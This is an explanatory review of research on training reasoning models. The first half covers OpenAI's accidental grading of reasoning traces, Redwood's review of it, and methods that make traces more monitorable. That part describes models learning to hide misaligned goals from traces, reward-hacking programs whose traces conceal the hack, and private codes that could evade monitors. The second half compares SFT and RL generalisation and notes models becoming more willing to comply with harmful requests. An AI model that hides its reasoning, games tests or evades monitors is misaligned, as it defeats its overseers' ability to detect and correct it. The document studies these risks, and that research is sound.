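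Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated in a post that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to build a process that caught most errors that let a model's reasoning trace affect its training score. One test is to alter the trace, leave the rest of the response alone, and check whether the score changes. Redwood also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own models' traces free of this training pressure.

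OpenAI later built a system to detect such errors and scanned its past training runs. It found that part of the RL for several GPT-5 models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, had exposed the traces to graders, the language models whose transcript scores feed into the reward.

### What OpenAI's evidence can exclude

OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects, and shared a draft of its analysis with Redwood before publication. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the evidence:

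- Seeing the trace made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores.
- The models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got a similar score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately trained with graders that could see the traces, and various properties of the traces did not change. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples to this pressure than the accident did for any released model.

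Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and wrote that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. Its main reservation was that a small effect on the scores could still add up over a very large training run.

The comparison of graders was too coarse to detect such an effect. OpenAI found that graders with and without access to the trace agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. If the two without access disagree 3 per cent of the time, as Redwood thinks plausible, an extra 1 per cent of disagreement caused by the trace could go unnoticed.

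Redwood gave an example of a change in the model's reasoning that the scores might not show. OpenAI used the affected grader for 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If one in a thousand of those traces mentioned a misaligned goal, and the grader marked down only those, it would penalise 15 in every million attempts, too few to change the average scores. The model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, and its monitorability score could stay the same because the rest of its reasoning hadn't changed.

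It is uncertain whether so little training could have this effect. Redwood suggests that it might still exceed the amount in almost any published experiment on the subject, because frontier RL runs are so large. But that comparison is weaker than it appears, because the review puts the affected share at 150 in a million when the correct figure is 15. If the whole run used ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, the correct share is about 150 million tokens. OpenAI's own experiments are also less reassuring here than they look, because they tested properties such as how confident a trace sounds, and rare mentions of misaligned goals might respond to training at a different rate.

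Redwood Research put the chance that the models had learned to suppress such mentions at around 3 per cent. Even if they had, it expected the traces to show when a model was trying to do something harmful. The suppression would mainly remove evidence about the model's goals, and later models trained on its outputs might learn the same suppression.

How convincing the case is also depends on how much readers trust OpenAI. Redwood found OpenAI's post very reasonable if they assume that the missing details support its conclusion, but not at all convincing if they assume that the company chose its evidence to persuade. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing the post.

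Redwood also warned against focusing only on these accidents. Rewarding a model's outputs can change its traces too, because habits learned in one carry over to the other. Anthropic's models seem to put less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's do, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects that this carryover explains more of the difference than the accidental grading does. If he is right, hiding the trace from the grader reduces the pressure on the trace but doesn't remove it.

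A commenter on Redwood's review suggested that SFT on traces could also teach a model that its reasoning ought to look nice, even if the traces came from a model that was easy to monitor. The commenter was unsure how much this matters in practice. It is a particular concern for verified traces because a developer who selects orderly solutions removes the confused or revealing ones.

### Does grading for correctness do the same damage?

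A process reward model (PRM) scores the steps in a trace for correctness, not for whether the model being trained is behaving well. Rewarding correct arithmetic therefore gives that model no direct reason to hide misconduct.

Step checking could still discourage disclosure as a by-product. Suppose a model has seen a leaked answer key for the pens problem. If its trace is just "the key says 8", final-answer reward gives it full marks. A strict step checker gives it nothing, because the trace contains no valid calculation, and gives full marks to a trace that presents the division and never mentions the key. The checker is right about the mathematics in both cases, but training would favour the less informative trace.

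There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. The step-reward experiments by Uesato, Kim, Agrawal and their colleagues measured accuracy, soundness or consistency, but did not test whether a monitor could still detect misconduct.

Their results suggest that the quality of the checker matters. Kim and colleagues rewarded claims that a chess engine had checked, and their model's traces became clearer and more closely tied to the final move. When Agrawal and colleagues rewarded only a learned PRM's scores, their small model wrote tidy steps but got few answers right. Rewarding steps that merely look correct seems more likely to make a trace misleading than rewarding steps that a program can confirm.

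The scope of the checker probably matters too. A program that scores only the mathematical claims it can extract would not penalise a remark about a leaked key, as long as the model also did the calculation. But a model that has to use a fixed template, as in the chess experiment, has little room for such a remark.

DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a reward can also favour honesty directly, since the model gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw in its proof than for denying it. This works because the verifier can judge the proof independently. Developers usually have no independent way to check whether a model has disclosed its reasons for an action.

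### Rewarding traces for being informative

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) propose an extra stage of training that rewards a trace for how much information it gives about the output that follows. The reward requires no labels of good or bad behaviour. It also uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. Anwar and colleagues note that earlier attempts to reward a monitor's accuracy directly produced only limited and inconsistent gains.

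The quantity they want to increase is the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), which is how much the trace Z reduces uncertainty about the output O once the prompt X is known. Within each GRPO group, the reward for an attempt compares how probable its output is after its own trace with how probable it is, on average, after all the traces in the group:

reward = (1 / output length) × [log P(output | own trace) − log(average of P(output | trace) over the group)]

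Suppose a model writes four programs for the same task. One program has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the part in square brackets is log(0.9 / 0.3), or about 1.1. If the program were equally probable after all four traces, the reward would be zero.

In the pens problem, if all four attempts answer 8 and each trace makes that answer equally likely, every trace gets a reward of zero, whether it divides or subtracts. The method does not measure whether the reasoning is sound, and it gives no signal when the output never varies. It suits tasks like programming, where outputs can differ in ways that matter for monitoring.

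A model could also earn this reward by inventing a private code, for example by starting its trace with a certain word whenever it is about to write a certain kind of program. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalize the model for changing what a trace means. They measure how far the outputs that follow a given trace have moved from those of the original model using the χ² divergence, which is large when the new model makes some outputs much more probable than the original model did.

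The informativeness reward applies only to the tokens of the trace, and the penalty applies only to the tokens of the output. Training also caps rewards at the 75th percentile of each group, so that it concentrates on the least informative traces instead of improving those that are already clear.

Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can improve under this training. It can keep its behaviour and describe it more openly, or it can change both its behaviour and its trace. Nothing in the method favours one over the other, and either could help a monitor.

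*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (February 2026) had already used the same estimate for a different purpose. It added the estimate to a reward that also included a monitor's verdict, to keep the traces informative under pressure from the monitor. One task was to translate mathematical statements into Lean. The basic reward was 1 for any code that compiled, so a model could receive it even if its Lean statement meant something different from the original.

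### How much monitorability came back

Anwar and colleagues tested their method on models whose traces had become less useful. One was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in a version that often wrote programs that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones, with traces that concealed this. A fixed monitor then read only the traces and tried to identify the hacks:

| Further training | Hacks the monitor caught | False alarms |
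|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Informativeness reward without the χ² limit | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Informativeness reward with the χ² limit | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The limit cut false alarms to a fifth but also made the monitor catch fewer hacks. On the g-mean² measure, the version without the limit would score higher, at 0.44 against 0.36. Anwar and colleagues prefer the version with the limit, which also produced more programs that passed the hidden tests. Their choice is reasonable where false alarms do serious harm, though the monitor still missed more than 60 per cent of the hacks.

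Longer traces explain little of the improvement. When Anwar and colleagues instead rewarded the model for writing more, its traces averaged 233 tokens, close to the 237 with their method, but the monitor caught only 3.9 per cent of the hacks.

In another experiment, they trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, which saves computation but can remove steps that a monitor needs. A language model rated each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contained all the necessary reasoning. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of these ratings. This score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond after 200 training steps of compression.

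| Test | Monitorability score before and after compression | Share of the loss recovered | Share of the token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 → 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 → 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.87 → 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, the method recovers most or all of the lost monitorability, but that claim is too strong for two of these three tests. The absolute changes are also small. On AIME, recovering 23.6 per cent of the loss raises the score by about 0.06 on a four-point scale. But the model had trained only on science questions, so any recovery on mathematics suggests that the effect carries over.

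The method also helped models whose traces nobody had deliberately damaged. Monitors got better at predicting unsafe responses from the traces, and so did probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, also reports that traces and outputs became more consistent with each other across settings.

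A more informative trace would be less useful if the same training made the model better at deliberately reshaping it. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee against this. On GPQA, they found no meaningful increase in the model's control over its traces after accounting for trace length.

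## Which training carries over to unfamiliar problems?

Unfamiliar problems can be harder or longer versions of familiar ones, problems from other branches of mathematics, or tasks outside mathematics, such as coding. A training method can help with one of these kinds but not the others.

### Early tests

Uesato and colleagues tested their models, trained on GSM8K's grade-school problems, on 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH. With majority voting, the error rate was 67.6 per cent for the model trained only on human solutions, 65.7 per cent for final-answer RL from five examples, 63.3 per cent for SFT followed by final-answer RL, and 63.2 per cent for SFT followed by RL with an ORM. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so these gaps are weak evidence of a real difference, and they found no trend by type of supervision. Their table omits the model trained by RL with a PRM,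 which would have tested step reward.

Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models, trained on MATH, on 234 questions from science and mathematics exams that came out after they had compiled the pretraining data. For each question a fixed model wrote 100 solutions, and the reward model picked one. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
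|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2 | 49.1 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 72.9 | 63.8 | 61.3 |

The ORM did worse than a plain vote on all three AP exams, and its small overall lead over the vote comes entirely from the AMC, a mathematics competition much like its training problems. The PRM beat the vote on all four tests. This is good evidence that the PRM's ability to pick correct solutions carries over to neighbouring subjects, though these tests, like the main experiment, did not measure producing solutions.

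### Imitation against reinforcement learning

Most later work compared SFT with final-answer RL. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), whose title became a popular slogan, used two tasks: a card game in which the model must combine four card values to make 24, and a navigation task with written directions. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, and the model steered by compass points. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the model had to steer with "left" and "right". Other tests changed the colour of the cards or the city.

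Both methods started from the same version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, already fine-tuned on the task, and used equal compute. The scores are percentages, and the rows with new directions count single steps:

| Test | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation as text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
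| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

RL raised every score, while SFT lowered them all. One SFT score fell from 81 to 1 per cent, probably because the model kept answering with compass points, which is a real but narrow failure. RL also had help from a verifier, which gave feedback on each attempt so the model could try again. RL added 6.0 points on the card game's new values with ten rounds of feedback, and 0.5 with one. It also needed some SFT first. Without any, every run failed because the base model's rambling answers couldn't be scored. After too much SFT, RL could not restore performance on the new rules.

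Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, moved further from the training problems. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, once by SFT on right-answer traces from the larger Qwen3-32B and once by GRPO on final answers, and then tested both models on other subjects:

| Test | Base model | SFT on teacher's traces | Final-answer RL |
|---|---|---|---|
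| Mathematics, average of four | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning, average of four | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The two methods transferred about equally well to science and planning. RL did much better on coding and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions in a conversation. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 published models and found the same advantage for RL, though the models differ in many other ways.

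The individual scores are a better guide than their summary measure, the Transferability Index, which divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. A second SFT model, trained on teacher responses without a long thinking phase, improved little in mathematics and so has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning, compared with 79.6 for RL. Nearly all of that comes from the planning test, where the base model's very low score inflated the relative gain.

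### Longer training changes the result

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 team) reproduced the weak transfer and then kept training. They used the same base model as Huan and colleagues and 20,480 mathematics traces with correct answers, also generated by Qwen3-32B. Scores on coding, science and instruction following fell at first, then recovered and passed the base model's.

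| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | Coding | GPQA | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| 20,480 traces, one pass | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| 2,500 traces, eight passes | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,480 traces, eight passes | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Only the tidy summaries from those traces | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human solutions to the same problems | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
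| Traces for Countdown, an arithmetic game | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Eight passes over a few traces clearly worked better than one pass over many, with the same number of updates and the same batch size. The Countdown traces contain almost no mathematical knowledge but a lot of trying, checking and backtracking, and the model used these habits on competition problems and science questions. The human solutions gave poor results, but they differ from the other traces in style as well as quality, and Chandra and colleagues had found that style alone can matter a great deal.

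Transfer also depended on the model. With the same traces, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test, and its responses stayed long. Ren and colleagues think weak models copy the length of the traces without learning to use the reasoning in them.

Training on mathematics traces also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. In 67 per cent of responses, they complied after producing a justification such as "for educational purposes", compared with 31 per cent after training on the summaries alone and 6 per cent for the base model. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model trained to persist through obstacles may treat its own refusal as another obstacle.

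They also ran GRPO on the same problems with the same number of updates, and SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests. They don't claim a general advantage for SFT, because the total compute differed and GRPO is sensitive to its settings. An October 2026 survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, likewise concludes that poor transfer from SFT may be due to unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent limit.

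Some of the reported failures may reflect answer format rather than reasoning. Huan and colleagues' SFT model scored 2.3 per cent on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of spotting false statements. Guessing would score far higher, so the model had most likely stopped giving its answers in the form the scoring program accepts. Ren and colleagues' one-pass model, with the same base and teacher, scored 75.2 per cent. A formatting failure still matters to users, but it is easier to repair than a lost ability.

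### Whose text does the model learn from?

In these comparisons, SFT usually trains a model on another model's traces, while RL trains it on its own attempts. When RL transfers better, the reason could therefore be the reward or the source of the text. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that process images, also examines the training data for an explanation, and describes an attempt to close the gap between the two methods by filtering that data.

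Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, separated the two. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with four methods and measured how much the model forgot, meaning how far its scores fell on unrelated tests:

| Source of the text | Learns only from good responses | Also pushes down bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
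| Elsewhere | SFT: much forgetting | SimPO: much forgetting |

1–0 Reinforce gives right answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0. This amounts to SFT on the model's own right answers, freshly sampled at every step, which makes it very close to expert iteration with an answer filter. It behaved like GRPO, so the difference came from the source of the text rather than from GRPO's negative weights.

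Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far training moves the model. They measure that distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much one set of probabilities differs from another. In a small image-recognition experiment, the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. For language models, it explained 71 per cent. Changes in the model's weights predicted forgetting much less well.

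The pens problem shows why training a model on its own text changes it less. Suppose that in 29 per cent of attempts the original model divides and multiplies, in 10 per cent it subtracts 4, in 1 per cent it uses algebra, and in the other 60 per cent it gets a wrong answer.

| Training target | Shift from the original model |
|---|---|
| Its own attempts with the right answer | log₂(1 / 0.40) = 1.3 bits |
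| Its own attempts with sound steps | log₂(1 / 0.30) = 1.7 bits |
| A teacher's algebra every time | log₂(1 / 0.01) = 6.6 bits |

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that keeping only the right answers, in their original proportions, is the smallest change that makes every answer right. They also proved that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the nearest such solution the model can represent. The proofs use the divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, but both directions predicted it well in the image experiment. In the pens example, checking the steps as well adds only 0.4 bits. If real models behave similarly, a developer could train on verified traces without much forgetting, provided the model wrote the traces itself.

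SFT doesn't necessarily cause more forgetting than RL, either. In the image experiment, SFT caused less forgetting than RL when its labels were chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL.

But a model can keep its old skills without getting better at unfamiliar problems, as happens when it isn't trained further. *RL's Razor* may explain why Huan and colleagues' SFT model got worse at conversation, but it explains much less well why training on Countdown helps with science.

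Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested gains on new tasks more directly by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and testing it on twelve other tasks. Final-answer RL raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. They then fine-tuned the base model on one right-answer trace per problem, written either by the stronger Qwen3-14B or by the RL-trained model. Neither version matched RL outside mathematics, but the RL-trained model's traces worked better than Qwen3-14B's, and a mixture with 30 per cent of Qwen3-14B's traces worked better still.

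The amount of text also mattered. RL had learned from eight attempts per problem and SFT from one. When Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many right-answer traces as RL had seen, about 39,000, it nearly matched RL. It did match RL when they added about 98,000 wrong-answer traces to equal RL's total, and with a tenth of the text from Qwen3-14B it did better than RL. They also had a language model label the solution methods in the traces, and found that larger training sets cover more of the rare methods. Models trained on the larger sets used those methods more often on the other tasks and solved more questions with them.

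This undermines the slogan, but it doesn't show that a developer can skip RL, because a model already trained with RL produced the best traces. It also doesn't support using verified traces, since most traces in the winning dataset ended in wrong answers. Format may again distort the scores. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, SFT on the stronger model's traces scored 1.1 per cent, well below guessing, while RL scored 45.7 per cent.

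### From short problems to long ones

For harder problems of the same kind, some of the best evidence comes from joining problems together. *Composition-RL* (2026) turns two mathematics problems into one by making the answer to the first a number in the second. Only the last answer earns a reward. Models trained on these pairs did much better on chains of three than models trained on the original problems:

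| Model size, billions of parameters | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Part of the gain may come from familiarity with joined problems. The paper also describes the pairs as a hidden form of process supervision. A wrong first answer usually makes the second wrong too, so the final-answer reward indirectly checks the first answer. It still wouldn't catch the faulty reasoning behind 12 − 4 = 8, because the right number is passed on to the next problem.

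Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that RL on Countdown carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to unseen arrangements of operations. The model learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) first, and remained unreliable on expressions that nest to the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it has only practised separately. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on chains of three to five algebra problems worked well if the earlier SFT had included chains of two. If SFT had covered only single problems, RL brought no improvement, even though the model had every skill it needed. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work in which RL did teach such combinations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*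 (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

Imitation shows a similar pattern. He, Yin and Peng (2024), in *Guiding Through Complexity*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B either on solutions to hard problems, about 13 steps long, or on solutions to the smaller problems inside them, about 6 steps long. The model trained on full-length solutions scored higher on hard tests, even when 90 per cent of those solutions had the wrong answer and all the short ones were correct.

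The quality of the steps mattered more than whether the answers were correct. Two teacher models both got about 90 per cent of the answers wrong, but the student of the teacher with more faulty steps scored 12 points lower on MATH. The teachers also differ in style, so the steps may not explain the whole gap. But the finding agrees with Puduppully and colleagues' results on synthetic word problems. Correct traces helped most on problems longer than those in training, although the model's own traces became less sound on these longer problems.

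### Step reward is the missing comparison

The cleanest test of step reward would be to train two copies of a model on their own attempts, changing only the reward, and then test both on unfamiliar problems. Palandye and colleagues trained their models this way, but tested them on the same kind of problem used in training.

*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) comes closest to answering this question. The study trained models with RL on logic tasks, using a reward that gave weight λ to whether the trace matched the expected one and 1 − λ to the final answer. On abductive problems, which ask for an explanation of given facts, performance fell below that of the model before RL when λ was 0, but recovered when λ was 0.2. The study's main measure counts an answer only if the trace passes a check, which favours a model rewarded for its trace. The problems are also artificial logic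 tasks, so the result is only weak evidence about mathematics.

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that RL with step rewards reached 78.7 per cent on a data-analysis benchmark, beating both SFT and final-answer RL. The model's outputs also stayed more varied, and its reward kept rising after final-answer training had stalled. But because the PRM was built for data analysis, the result shows only that step rewards can work outside mathematics. It doesn't show whether training with step rewards in mathematics helps with other kinds of problems.

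### Where evidence is lacking

| Method | Harder or longer problems | Other branches of mathematics | Outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of verified traces | Some, mostly from synthetic problems | No good evidence | Good only for traces with checked answers |
| Step reward | No good evidence | No good evidence for training; PRMs pick solutions well | No good evidence |
| Final-answer reward | Good, for small models | Little | Good, but gains vary |

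The middle column is nearly empty because few researchers train models on one branch of mathematics and test them on another. The usual training sets mix algebra, geometry and number theory, so researchers can't tell which branch produced a gain on a new competition. Uesato and colleagues' pre-algebra test changed the difficulty and the format along with the subject.

Final-answer reward has the most evidence of benefit outside mathematics, but the benefit is uneven. Xiong and colleagues cite work by Zhoujun Cheng and others in which models improved at rarer kinds of task only after training on data for those tasks.

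In their imitation experiments, the teams led by Huan, Ren and Hou all checked the final answers of the traces but not the steps. Nobody has yet compared how training on step-checked and answer-checked traces from the same model affects performance on tasks outside mathematics.
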